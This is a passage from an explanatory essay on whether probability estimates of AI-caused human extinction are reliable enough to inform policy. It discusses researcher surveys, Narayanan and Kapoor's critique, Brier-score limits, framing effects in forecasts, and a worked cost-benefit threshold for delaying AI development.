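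More than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor considered three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count how many similar drivers crashed last year, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, which leaves the third way, personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on such a judgement makes it look far more reliable than it is.

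Shendruk makes the same complaint about Hubinger's 10%, saying it sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Even Hinton partly agrees. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

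A good forecasting record helps less than one might expect. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). If the true probability is q, someone who forecasts p has an average penalty that is higher than a perfect forecaster's by

(p − q)².

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1%. Someone who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten but gets an extra penalty of only 0.000081. Someone who says 60% for a fair coin toss gets an extra penalty of 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Superforecasters can therefore have excellent records without anyone knowing whether they can tell 0.1% from 1%. Also, the questions in one study of their accuracy stayed open for an average of 214 days, whereas forecasts for 2100 cover more than 70 years.

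The format of a question can affect estimates more than what respondents know. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Experts may be less easily swayed, but the estimates of the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration also changed. Their median risk estimate after two escalating accidents was 37% in a quick forecast and 17% when they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version.

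These objections apply to an estimate of 0.1% as much as to one of 20%, since the skeptics' low figures also come from judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore an equally good reason to reject a policy that depends on the risk being exactly 10% and one that depends on it being negligible.

Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the problem either, because a government that decides against a safety measure has in effect judged the risk too small, or the measure too weak, to justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favoring policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. This works for cheap measures such as testing and incident reporting, which both groups in the adversarial collaboration could support.

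It works less well for measures with large drawbacks. In the earlier example, a year's delay led to 600,000 deaths and research removed a tenth of the risk, so the delay was worthwhile if the total risk of extinction was above about 0.07%. The skeptics' median of 0.12% is above that threshold. If the delay led to six million deaths, the threshold would be about 0.7%, and the choice would depend on which group was right.
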